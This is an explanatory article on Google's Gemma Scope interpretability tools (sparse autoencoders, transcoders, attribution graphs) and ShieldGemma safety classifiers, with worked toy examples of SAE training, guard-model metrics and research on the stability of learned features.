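# Gemma Scope and ShieldGemma: Google's open interpretability tools and safety classifiers

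## What Google released and the ideas needed to follow it

Gemma Scope and ShieldGemma are two sets of free safety tools that Google has released around Gemma, its family of open-weight language models. Gemma Scope is used to examine a model's internal state, mainly with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). These small networks rewrite that state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise. ShieldGemma is a set of classifiers that take text or an image, together with a written policy, and return a probability that the content breaks the policy.

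Despite their similar names, Gemma Scope and ShieldGemma have little in common. Gemma Scope lists the directions active inside a Gemma model at each word, with their strengths, but doesn't judge whether the text is acceptable. ShieldGemma makes that judgment without showing what happened inside the chatbot that wrote the text. Because it reads finished content, ShieldGemma can screen the output of any company's system, while an SAE fits only the model whose internal states it was trained on.

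### Gemma and Gemini

Google DeepMind's *Gemma* page describes Gemma as a family of lightweight open models that share their technology with Gemini. Gemini is Google's line of much larger, closed models, which power its chatbot and its paid service for developers.

For a safety researcher, the difference between Gemma and Gemini is access to the weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that are learned in training and make up the model. Anyone can download Gemma's weights, run the model on their own hardware, stop the computation partway, and record or change the intermediate numbers. According to Google's *Gemma 4* announcement, even the largest models of the current generation fit on a single high-end Nvidia processor. Outsiders can only send Gemini prompts through Google's servers and receive its responses. They can't see the intermediate numbers, so they can't train an SAE on Gemini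 or check what Google's employees find there.

The meaning of "open" has also changed over time. Google released earlier generations of Gemma under its own, more restrictive licence. Gemma 4 was the first to use the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, as The Decoder reports in *Google's Gemma 4 is now available with Apache 2.0 licensing*. *Inside the Gemmaverse* (Farabet and Lacombe, 2026) puts total downloads across generations above one billion by August 2026.

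Google also says that Gemma 4 came out of the same research as Gemini 3. Shared research doesn't establish that the two models work the same way internally, so we would need separate evidence that findings about one hold for the other.

### The releases, 2024 to 2026

Google DeepMind's announcement *Gemma Scope* (31 July 2024) introduced more than 400 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for two sizes of Gemma 2, 2B and 9B. These labels give the number of parameters (in effect, weights) in billions. The first ShieldGemma, for text, also came out at the end of July. Google's *ShieldGemma* documentation lists it in 2B, 9B and 27B sizes, which let developers trade speed against performance.

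Google released ShieldGemma 2 with Gemma 3 on 12 March 2025. *Safer and Multimodal* (Kurniawan, Zeng and Mullins, 2025) describes it as a 4B model that checks images for sexually explicit content, dangerous content and violence. Despite its name, ShieldGemma 2 does not replace the original ShieldGemma. Google's documentation still listed both in January 2026, the original for text and ShieldGemma 2 for images.

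Gemma Scope 2, by contrast, is a direct successor to Gemma Scope. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (19 December 2025) covers every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It includes both SAEs and transcoders, which are sparse networks that learn to reproduce what one part of the model computes.

Google released Gemma 4 on 2 April 2026, according to the date on *Introducing Gemma 4 on Google Cloud* (Seroter, 2026). The company does not appear to have released a version of either tool for it. The launch announcement mentions neither. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page still described tools for Gemma 3, and its *ShieldGemma 2* page listed only classifiers built on Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. This matters less for ShieldGemma, since an older classifier can still screen a newer model's text. For Gemma Scope, it means that Google's own dictionaries (the sets of directions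 that SAEs learn) only go up to Gemma 3. Decode Research, an outside group, has partly filled this gap with SAEs for Gemma 4, released in May 2026 according to *Gemma 4 SAEs* (2026) on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing such dictionaries.

It is unclear whether Google will follow. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", although the same post released a large new set of them.

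### Inside a transformer

Gemma is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current chatbots. It splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, it keeps a vector called the residual stream, a list of numbers that is typically a few thousand entries long in models of this size. The model's layers run in sequence, and each one reads the residual stream and adds something to it.

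A toy version with three numbers per token shows the bookkeeping. Take the sentence "it was raining cats and dogs", and suppose that the vector for "dogs" enters a layer as (2, 0, 1). The layer has two parts:

- The attention sublayer lets a token draw on the tokens before it. Here it can bring over information from "raining" and "cats". Suppose it adds (0, 1, 0), so that the vector becomes (2, 1, 1).
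- The MLP sublayer (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each token's vector separately. Suppose it adds (−1, 0, 3), so that the vector leaves the layer as (1, 1, 4).

The next layer starts from (1, 1, 4). After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the latest token into a probability for every possible next token. It then picks one of those tokens and repeats the process.

An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. The word covers both the residual stream, here (1, 1, 4), and what each sublayer adds to it, here (0, 1, 0) and (−1, 0, 3). The distinction matters for Gemma Scope because Google trained separate SAEs on the residual stream and on the sublayer outputs. Activations at different layers can also represent different kinds of information. In an example from Google DeepMind's 2024 announcement, early layers might retrieve the fact that Michael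 Jordan plays basketball, while later layers might represent something more abstract, such as whether a text is factual.

### Directions and superposition

Gemma Scope rests on the hypothesis that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that the concept's strength is how far the activation extends in that direction. If the direction (0, 0, 1) stood for "this is part of an idiom", the vector (1, 1, 4) would contain that concept with strength 4. Google DeepMind found a direction in Gemma 2 that apparently has to do with idioms. It is active on "hot" in a phrase about hot cakes and on "nail" in "hit the nail on the head".

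Neurons, the individual units inside the network, are active for many unrelated things, as the 2024 announcement explains. Early interpretability researchers had hoped that each concept would have its own neuron, which would have made such directions easy to find.

The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. For example, a flat circle has room for only two perpendicular directions, but three arrows of length 1 drawn from its centre, 120 degrees apart, can each represent a concept. You read a concept off an activation by measuring how far the activation extends along that concept's arrow.

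If only the first concept is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ignoring the negative readings gives the right answer. If the first two are present together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. Ignoring the negative reading still identifies the right pair, but at half strength. If all three are present, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, so all three readings are zero.

So the scheme works as long as few concepts are active at once, which Google DeepMind assumes is true of language. Text about Einstein may involve relativity, and text about omelettes may involve eggs, but hardly any text involves both. The team thinks it likely that a model can detect millions or even billions of concepts while any one activation mixes only a few of them. A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the mixing by searching for a large set of directions, only a few of which are needed to rebuild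 each activation. The directions it finds are not guaranteed to be the ones the model uses. Google DeepMind says researchers "hope" they are, and much of the later argument about Gemma Scope is about whether this is true.

Some researchers dispute the claim that individual neurons are hard to interpret. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that MLP neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely when studied within small circuits. If that result holds, there is less need for learned dictionaries inside MLP sublayers. It has less bearing on the residual stream, which has no neurons of this kind.

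### Probes, steering, and base and chat models

A linear probe, an older and simpler way to look for a concept, is a classifier trained on labeled activations from a model. To build one for idioms, a researcher could collect a thousand phrases, mark which are idioms, record the activation for each at some layer, and fit one weight per number in the activation, plus a constant. In the toy model, the fitted probe might use the weights (0, 0, 1) and subtract 2. Applied to (1, 1, 4), it gives 4 − 2 = 2, which is above zero, so the probe classifies the phrase as an idiom.

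Someone has to decide what a probe should look for before training it. An SAE is trained without labels and can find things nobody thought to look for, but people then have to read the texts on which each direction is active to work out what it means. Much of the case for SAEs depends on whether that advantage justifies the resources they require, since a probe requires very few.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. Steering is a more direct test, in which a researcher adds a direction to the activations or removes one while the model runs, and checks whether the behaviour changes. In an example from the Gemma Scope 2 announcement, the model replies by default that, as a large language model, it has no feelings or personal preferences. With a set of "pirate" features switched on, it replies that its favourite activity is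 plundering for treasure. The example is hand-picked, and even a clean steering result shows only that adding a direction can produce a behaviour, not that the model relies on that direction when it runs normally.

Such experiments also depend on which version of a model is studied. Google DeepMind's model card for Gemma 4 lists pre-trained and instruction-tuned variants, and earlier generations have the same split. The pre-trained or base model has only learned to continue text, so given "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with another quiz question. The instruction-tuned or chat model has been trained further to follow requests and hold a conversation, so it answers "Paris". File names label the two versions "pt" and "it". For example, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* contains the Gemma Scope 2 tools for the 4B chat model of Gemma 3. Refusals and jailbreaks (prompts that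 get round a model's safety training) mostly concern chat models, since those are the ones the public talks to.

### Guard models

ShieldGemma comes from a different field, content moderation. It is a set of guard models, which are classifiers that label a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Suppose a user asks how to open a neighbour's front door without a key. The guard model first scores the question against a policy, and if the score is too high, the application doesn't pass the question to the chatbot. Otherwise the chatbot drafts an answer, and the guard model scores the draft before the user sees it.

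Checking the user's question and checking the model's answer catch different failures, because an innocent question can lead to a harmful answer and a harmful question may get only a polite refusal. Kurniawan and colleagues similarly recommend ShieldGemma 2 as a filter on the inputs to models that read images and the outputs of models that generate them.

A guard model does not change the chatbot, so a developer can add one to a system they cannot retrain. But each check requires an extra model run, and the guard sometimes makes mistakes.

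### Precision, recall, F1 and AU-PRC

In those mistakes, the guard either blocks harmless content or lets harmful content through. ShieldGemma returns a probability, so someone has to choose the threshold above which the application blocks content. Raising it reduces the first kind of mistake but increases the second. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the paper on the image classifier, criticises some existing safety classifiers for returning only "safe" or "unsafe", because applications differ in how much risk they can tolerate. For example, a homework helper for children would need a lower threshold than a forum for crime novelists.

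Suppose a classifier scores ten messages, four of which break the policy. It gives the four violating messages scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.30, and the six harmless ones 0.80, 0.55, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. Precision is the share of flagged messages that break the policy. Recall is the share of violating messages that the classifier flags. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

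| Threshold | Messages flagged | Of these, violating | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 5 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 1.00 | 0.73 |

The same classifier's F1 ranges from 0.67 to 0.75 across the rows. The highest value, 0.75, is its "optimal F1", meaning F1 at the best threshold. Kurniawan and colleagues report this measure for ShieldGemma 2 on an internal Google benchmark. A developer who has to fix a threshold before seeing the data will usually get a somewhat lower F1.

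AU-PRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, avoids choosing a threshold by summarising performance across all of them. A common way to compute it is to go down the list from the highest score, note the precision at each violating message, and average those values. In the example the four values are 1.00, 1.00, 0.75 and 0.57, so the AU-PRC is 0.83. A perfect ranking would score 1, and a random one would score roughly the share of violating items in the test set, which is 0.4 here but would be 0.1 if only one message in ten broke the policy. An AU-PRC of 0.83 would be much harder to achieve with so few violating messages, so scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable.

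## How the Gemma 2 sparse autoencoders work and how they were trained

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which turns an activation into a long list of values, most of them zero, and a decoder, which turns that list back into an approximation of the activation. Each value measures how strongly one latent, a learned direction, is active on the current token. The SAEs in the first Gemma Scope release have between 16,384 and about a million latents.

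### From an activation to latents and back

The encoder computes a pre-activation for each latent by multiplying each number in the activation by a learned weight, adding up the results and adding a constant. For example, a toy SAE might have four latents and receive the activation (0.6, 0.7, 0.2). If the first latent has the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the constant −0.02, its pre-activation is 0.36 + 0.56 + 0 − 0.02 = 0.9. The other three pre-activations might be 0.3, −0.2 and 1.4.

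Early SAEs passed each latent's value through a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Gemma Scope uses a JumpReLU, which has a learned threshold for each latent and sets values below it to zero.

| Latent | Pre-activation | Threshold | After ReLU | After JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
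| 3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0 |

ReLU leaves three latents active and JumpReLU leaves one. Latent 4 has the highest pre-activation but stays off under JumpReLU because its threshold is even higher.

The decoder multiplies each active latent's value by that latent's direction, then adds the results and a constant vector (zero in this example). If latent 1 has the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), the reconstruction is 0.9 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.54, 0.72, 0). The original activation minus the reconstruction is (0.06, −0.02, 0.2), and the squares of these errors add up to 0.044.

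In symbols, with x for the activation, f for the list of latent values and x̂ for the reconstruction:

- f = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
- x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec
- loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

Training adjusts the weights, constants and thresholds to reduce the loss. The first term of the loss is the squared error. In the second term, ‖f‖₀ is the number of latents active on the token, and each active latent adds λ to the loss. Researchers describe an SAE by its L0, which is the average of ‖f‖₀ over many tokens.

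Whether latent 2 should have been active depends on λ. Suppose its direction is (0, 0, 1). Activating it would change the reconstruction to (0.54, 0.72, 0.3) and cut the squared error from 0.044 to 0.014. With λ at 0.05, the total loss would still rise from 0.094 to 0.114, so the latent should stay off. With λ at 0.01, the total loss would fall from 0.054 to 0.034, so it should be active. A lower λ therefore gives an SAE with more active latents and a more accurate reconstruction.

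### Why the thresholds help, and why they are hard to train

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced this kind of SAE shortly before Gemma Scope came out, and the two papers share most of their authors. It describes how a latent's pre-activation is often slightly above zero even when its concept is absent. A ReLU SAE can remove these false positives only by lowering the latent's constant, which also lowers the correct activations. For example, lowering the constant by 0.5 turns a correct activation of 0.9 into 0.4. A threshold removes the false positives and leaves the 0.9 unchanged.

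The usual penalty in ReLU SAEs makes the underestimation worse because it depends on the sum of the latent values (the L1 norm) instead of the number of active latents. If a single latent with a direction of length 1 should have the value a, the SAE sets its actual value f to minimise (a − f)² + λf. The minimum is at f = a − λ/2, so every active latent is too small by λ/2. An L0 penalty avoids this because it is the same for large and small nonzero values.

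Researchers tolerate the L1 penalty because it is easy to train with. Training computes how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. But a slight change to a threshold almost never changes the loss. For example, moving latent 2's threshold from 0.5 to 0.49 makes no difference to a token with a pre-activation of 0.3. The loss jumps when the threshold passes 0.3 and is flat everywhere else, so the gradient is zero and the threshold never moves.

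The way out is to consider the average loss over many tokens, which changes smoothly. Raising the threshold a little switches the latent off on the few tokens whose pre-activations were just above it. Each of those tokens saves λ and usually loses some accuracy. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that the slope of the average loss is

(average rise in squared error for tokens at the threshold − λ) × (density of tokens at the threshold).

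Suppose switching the latent off raises the squared error on these tokens by 0.03 on average. Training then raises the threshold if λ is 0.05, because the slope is negative, but lowers it if λ is 0.01.

Both quantities have to be estimated from a batch of tokens. Hardly any token has a pre-activation exactly at the threshold, so the method uses every token whose pre-activation falls in a narrow window around it. It does this with a straight-through estimator, which computes the SAE's output with the real jump but replaces the jump with a steep ramp as wide as the window when calculating gradients. Averaged over the batch, these substitute gradients equal the estimate of the slope given above.

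Google DeepMind set the window's width to 0.001 for all of Gemma Scope, after rescaling the activations to an average squared length of 1. A wider window includes tokens too far from the threshold, which gives good sparsity but a less accurate reconstruction. A window that is too narrow contains so few tokens that the estimate is mostly noise, and the thresholds may not train at all.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B to compare JumpReLU with two alternatives. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of the highest pre-activations on every token, and Gated SAEs use a separate gate to decide which latents are active. At equal L0, JumpReLU reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated SAEs, and as well as or slightly better than TopK. It also takes less compute to train than either and, unlike TopK, can use more latents on some tokens than on others. The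 researchers call it a "mild improvement". A drawback is that JumpReLU SAEs have more latents that are active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do, and these tend to be harder to interpret. Such latents made up less than 0.06% of the total in any SAE tested.

### What the release contains

In each layer, Google DeepMind trained separate SAEs on the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP sublayer, and the residual stream at the end of the layer. The attention SAEs take the heads' outputs joined into one vector, just before the sublayer converts that vector into what it adds to the residual stream.

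| Gemma 2 model | Latents per SAE | Sites and layers | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base (26 layers) | 16K, 65K | All sites, all layers | 4 billion (16K), 8 billion (65K) |
| | 32K, 131K, 262K, 524K | Residual stream, layer 12 | 8 billion |
| | 1M | Residual stream, layers 5, 12, 19 | 16 billion |
| 9B base (42 layers) | 16K, 131K | All sites, all layers | 4 billion (16K), 8 billion (131K) |
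| | 32K, 65K, 262K, 524K | Residual stream, layer 20 | 8 billion |
| | 1M | Residual stream, layers 9, 20, 31 | 16 billion |
| 27B base (46 layers) | 131K | Residual stream, layers 10, 22, 34 | 8 billion |
| 9B chat | 16K, 131K | Residual stream, layers 9, 20, 31 | 4 billion (16K), 8 billion (131K) |

Counting each combination of model, site, layer and width once gives 431 SAEs with about 34 million latents, consistent with Google's figures of "more than 400" and "more than 30 million". Many latents probably overlap. Google trained several versions of each combination with different values of λ, so the full release has over 2,000 sets of weights. The file names give the average L0. For example, Google DeepMind's release page points to a 16K SAE at layer 20 of the 2B model in a folder called "average_l0_71", which means about 71 latents are active per token on average. The release also has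 one set of transcoders, for the 2B base model.

Gemma Scope's main novelty was covering every layer of the 2B and 9B models. Earlier work on modern language models had mostly trained SAEs on the residual stream at a single layer, often in models that outsiders couldn't access. Researchers need SAEs at every step to follow a computation from one layer to the next, so they can't do this in the 27B model, which has SAEs at only three layers.

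### Data, storage and computing power

Google DeepMind produced the training data by running the Gemma 2 models on mostly English text of the kind used to pre-train the first Gemma. The team recorded the activations, excluding those for the tokens that mark the start and end of a text, and shuffled them in groups of about a million. It also rescaled the activations by a fixed factor for each site. Raw activations can differ in size by several orders of magnitude between sites, so without rescaling, the same sparsity coefficient λ would have very different effects.

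The activations took up about 20 pebibytes of disk space. According to the team, storing activations for 8 billion tokens from one site in one layer of the 9B model takes about 100 tebibytes (about 110 trillion bytes) at 32 bits per number. That is roughly 13,700 bytes per token, or about 3,400 numbers per activation, which is a reasonable length for a model of this size.

The total storage figure is also plausible. The 9B model has 42 × 3 = 126 sites, which at 100 TiB each come to 12.3 PiB. Google gives 17 PiB for the 2B and 9B models together, which leaves 4.7 PiB for the 2B model's 78 sites, or about 62 TiB per site. A lower figure per site makes sense because the smaller model has shorter activations. The rest of the 20 PiB covers the 16-billion-token runs, the 27B model and spare data.

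The team estimated that storing activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as running the language model again to regenerate them.

Training a single SAE is fairly quick. The team reports 45 milliseconds per batch for a 131K SAE on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. With 4,096 activations per batch, training on 8 billion tokens would take about 1.95 million batches, or roughly a day. The whole project, however, used more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. Few academic groups could have paid for this, which is a large part of why the release was useful to them.

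### How accurately the SAEs reconstruct activations

Google DeepMind tested the SAEs on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens, about two million tokens, using two measures of accuracy. The main one, delta loss, is how much worse the model gets at predicting the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. The other, the fraction of variance unexplained, is the SAE's squared error divided by the squared error from always predicting the average activation. In the toy example, if always predicting the average gave a mean squared error of 0.5, an SAE with a mean squared error of 0.044 would leave about 9% of the variance unexplained.

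The fraction of variance unexplained is about the same at all three sites, but delta loss is consistently higher for the residual stream. The team's explanation is that every later layer reads the residual stream, so even a small error there affects all later computation. The output of one attention or MLP sublayer is a small part of that stream, and the model can tolerate a fairly large error in it. A low delta loss on an MLP output is therefore weak evidence that the SAE has captured what the MLP computes, because the SAE could miss much of it and barely affect the model's predictions.

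Accuracy also depends on a token's position in the text. In 131K SAEs at the middle layer of the 9B model, the reconstruction error is close to zero on the first few tokens and then rises quickly. It levels off after about 100 tokens for attention outputs and more gradually for the residual stream. For MLP outputs, it peaks around the tenth token and then declines slightly. The team suspects that attention does more when there is more earlier text to draw on, while MLP sublayers mostly process short local patterns. Delta loss was too noisy to show a clear trend, although it also seemed slightly lower at the start. Results from short prompts may therefore look better than results from long conversations.

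The team also compared how the SAEs performed on different types of text from the Pile, a public collection of training data. Delta loss was lowest on a set of mathematics problems, possibly because these are formulaic. The SAEs did worst on Europarl, which contains proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages, probably because their training data was mostly English. The team didn't test this explanation by training an SAE on multilingual text. Gemma Scope will probably miss more when used to study jailbreaks in Polish or Greek than in English.

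### Whether people can interpret the latents

Accurate reconstruction is of little use if people can't tell what the latents stand for. Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested how interpretable the latents were in a blinded study with five raters. The study covered 81 SAEs, spanning three designs (JumpReLU, TopK and Gated), three sites, three layers of Gemma 2 9B and three levels of L0. Each rater looked at one latent from every SAE, with examples of text on which it was active, and judged whether it mostly stood for a single concept by answering "yes", "maybe" or "no". The 405 answers showed similar patterns for all three designs.

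The study's results are enough to conclude that JumpReLU achieves its accuracy without making latents less interpretable. They provide little evidence about any particular SAE in the release, because raters judged five latents from each SAE in the study. The study also compared trained SAEs only with each other, so we can't tell how often the raters would have said "yes" to a random direction.

The same paper includes an automated test with such a baseline. Google's Gemini Flash model wrote a description of each latent from example texts, then used the description to predict how active the latent would be on each token. The researchers tested 1,000 latents in each of 154 SAEs and measured the correlation between predicted and actual values. Trained SAEs scored much higher than one with random weights, which still scored clearly above zero. The test was somewhat easy because Gemini Flash made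 its predictions on the same texts it had used to write the descriptions, though this time without the true values.

### Feature splitting

The SAEs range in width from 16,000 to a million latents. Wider SAEs reconstruct more accurately at the same L0, but feature splitting complicates the choice of width. In feature splitting, one latent in a narrow SAE corresponds to several more specialised latents in a wider one. For example, Anthropic found that a latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

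To help researchers study this, Google DeepMind trained sets of residual-stream SAEs at layer 12 of the 2B model and layer 20 of the 9B model, with six SAEs in each set and widths doubling from 16K to 524K. The SAEs in a set share the same values of λ. The 1M SAEs use different values, so they aren't included. In the 9B set, most latents are active on fewer tokens as the width grows, as expected if they are becoming more specialised. This alone doesn't show whether the extra latents capture anything new or only divide the old concepts more finely.

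Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found that wider SAEs both capture information that narrower ones miss and repeat information that narrower ones already cover. Their method, SAE stitching, inserts a latent from a wider SAE into a narrower one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent has added information that the narrow SAE lacked. If it gets worse, the narrow SAE already covered that information and the new latent duplicates it. As an example of added information, a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents had one for the phrase "make sure", while the SAE with 768 had nothing similar. The work mostly used SAEs for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, along with two from Gemma Scope.

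Wider SAEs also merge concepts, which fits less well with the idea that they come closer to the model's basic units. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with three shapes that each come in three colours. A narrow SAE can use six latents, one for each colour and one for each shape, and describe a blue square with two of them. A wider SAE can use nine latents, one for each combination, and describe a blue square with just one. Since the loss adds a penalty of λ for every active latent, training favours a "blue square" latent even if the model itself represents colour and shape separately.

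To look for such merging, they trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. It broke a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that stood for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and it could also split a direction into meaningful parts that the model never uses separately.

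### Dependence on the random seed

Two SAEs of the same width can also differ because training starts from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one to one and counted a match as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder weights and the decoder directions (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular).

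By this standard, two SAEs with 32,000 latents for Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. The overlap fell as the SAEs got wider and rose with longer training. Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret, so each training run missed interpretable latents that another run found.

It is uncertain how far this applies to Gemma Scope, because Paulo and Belrose tested TopK, Gated and ReLU SAEs but not JumpReLU. They also learned from the DeepMind team that every Gemma Scope SAE started from the same seed, so nobody can measure seed dependence within the release. The shared seed may also partly explain any matches between latents in neighbouring layers.

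The closest evidence comes from Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, who compared designs on GPT-2 at a width of 16,384. They call a latent stable if a similar one appears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appears in at most 5%. At an L0 of about 60, the results were:

| Design | Stable | Unstable | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
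| ReLU with L1 penalty | 81% | 0.3% | 83% |
| JumpReLU | 62% | 3.4% | 88% |
| TopK | 52% | 9.8% | 89% |

JumpReLU falls in between, which suggests that the TopK figures overstate the problem for Gemma Scope. But these SAEs were no wider than the narrowest in Gemma Scope, and in Paulo and Belrose's tests, overlap fell as width increased.

Estimates of the overlap vary widely. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that only 1.1% to 3.9% of latents matched across seeds in TopK SAEs for several models, including Gemma 3. Differences in matching rules and widths account for some of the spread, and the amount of training may account for more. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. In one TopK-style design, 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5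 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, even though the reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. Gemma Scope's SAEs were each trained on at least 4 billion tokens, which should help, but in Gerasimov and colleagues' TopK runs about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion.

The main defence of SAEs is that a dictionary can be useful without being the only correct one, much as a country can be divided into provinces or into river basins. Paulo and Belrose themselves describe an SAE as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the activations, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and keeping the one that suits the task. Separate tests are needed to show how useful SAEs are in practice compared with simpler methods.

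Gerasimov and colleagues give a more specific reason not to worry too much about unstable latents. Removing stable latents from an SAE did far more damage to its reconstructions than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents also covered much the same region of activation space in every run, though the runs divided it up differently. To make results more consistent, *Beyond SAEs* (2026) proposes finding the best combination of directions separately for each activation, and it reports better agreement between runs.

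This defence covers some uses of Gemma Scope better than others. A researcher who wants to steer the model towards French needs only a direction that works, even if another seed would have produced a slightly different one. Claims about which concepts the model has are riskier, because they may depend on the dictionary. The riskiest claim is that a concept is absent. If a search of one SAE finds no latent for deception, a wider SAE or one trained from another seed may still have one.

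## Transcoders, crosscoders and the Gemma 3 release

An SAE describes a model's state at one point, but not how the model reached that state. Suppose one SAE has an active latent for Polish surnames just before an MLP sublayer, and another has an active latent for Poland just after it. Neither SAE shows whether the first latent led to the second. Gemma Scope 2 adds several kinds of dictionary that cover the steps between states. Google also changed how it trains dictionaries, partly to correct a flaw that outside researchers had found in the first Gemma Scope.

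### What a transcoder learns

A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but a different target. An SAE rebuilds its own input, while a transcoder takes the input of an MLP sublayer and tries to produce that sublayer's output:

- SAE: error = ‖x − x̂‖²
- Transcoder: error = ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖²

In the toy model from the first section, the MLP sublayer received (2, 1, 1) and added (−1, 0, 3). An SAE on the MLP output would receive (−1, 0, 3) and be trained to reconstruct it. A transcoder would receive (2, 1, 1) and be trained to produce (−1, 0, 3), so its latents have to represent steps in the computation.

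*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) explains why SAEs are not enough to trace circuits through an MLP layer. An SAE latent before the MLP affects a latent after it through thousands of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Suppose the earlier latent represents Polish surnames. A researcher can switch it off on one prompt and see the later latent weaken, but that doesn't show whether Polish surnames always have this effect or whether English surnames would have it too.

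Transcoder latents seem to be at least as easy to interpret as SAE latents. In a blind comparison of 50 random latents of each kind from the small model Pythia 410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable, a difference too small to mean much. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports a clearer result from a model built so that its MLP outputs are sparse sums of known vectors. An SAE could in principle represent these outputs perfectly, yet transcoders did better on every metric, at two levels of sparsity and with several training methods.

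### Why the links become linear

The benefit for tracing computations comes from the way sublayers add to the residual stream. If transcoders replace the MLP sublayers, each active latent adds its activation times its decoder direction. A later latent's pre-activation is linear in that stream, so the earlier latent contributes

activation of the earlier latent × (its decoder direction · the later latent's encoder weights).

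Suppose the earlier latent has activation 2 and decoder direction (0, 0.6, 0.8), and the later latent has encoder weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The product in brackets is 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7, so the contribution is 1.4. If the activation doubles, so does the contribution. The 0.7 depends only on the learned weights, so it is the same for every prompt.

Attention makes this harder, because a token also receives information from earlier tokens. An attention head multiplies each earlier token's vector by a fixed matrix, then adds up the results in proportion to its attention scores. The scores depend on the text in a nonlinear way, but researchers can record them on one prompt and treat them as constants. They can do the same with the factor by which the model rescales the residual stream before each sublayer. The remaining computation is linear, so a latent on one token has a well-defined contribution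 to a latent on another. However, links through attention hold only for that prompt.

Researchers can sometimes infer what a latent does from the weights alone. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the starting vector of every token in GPT-2's vocabulary by the encoder weights of one first-layer latent. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk" and "kowski", which suggested a latent for Polish surnames before anyone had looked at text that activated it.

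### An attribution graph for one prompt

An attribution graph shows which latents led to a particular output, and how. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* developed the method on an 18-layer language model, and *circuit-tracer*, a public software library, applies it to open models. Google used it on the 1B chat model with the prompt "The National Data Authority (N", where the natural continuation is "DA". The latents and numbers below are invented to show how the method works.

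1. Run the model on the prompt and record the attention scores, the rescaling factors, and the input and output of every MLP sublayer.
2. Run the transcoders on the recorded inputs and list the active latents. Wherever a transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output, add the difference to the graph as an "error node", so that the total still matches what the model computed.
3. Calculate every link between input tokens, latents, error nodes and possible next tokens.
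4. Work backwards from "DA", keep the nodes that contribute most, and drop the rest.

Suppose the main contributor to "DA" is a latent on the last token that stands for "the next letters are DA". Its pre-activation of 3.0 might break down as follows:

| Source | Activation | Link | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Word begins with D", on "Data" | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| "Word begins with A", on "Authority" | 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
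| "Inside an acronym", on "N" | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 40 other latents together | | | 0.1 |
| Error nodes | | | 0.2 |
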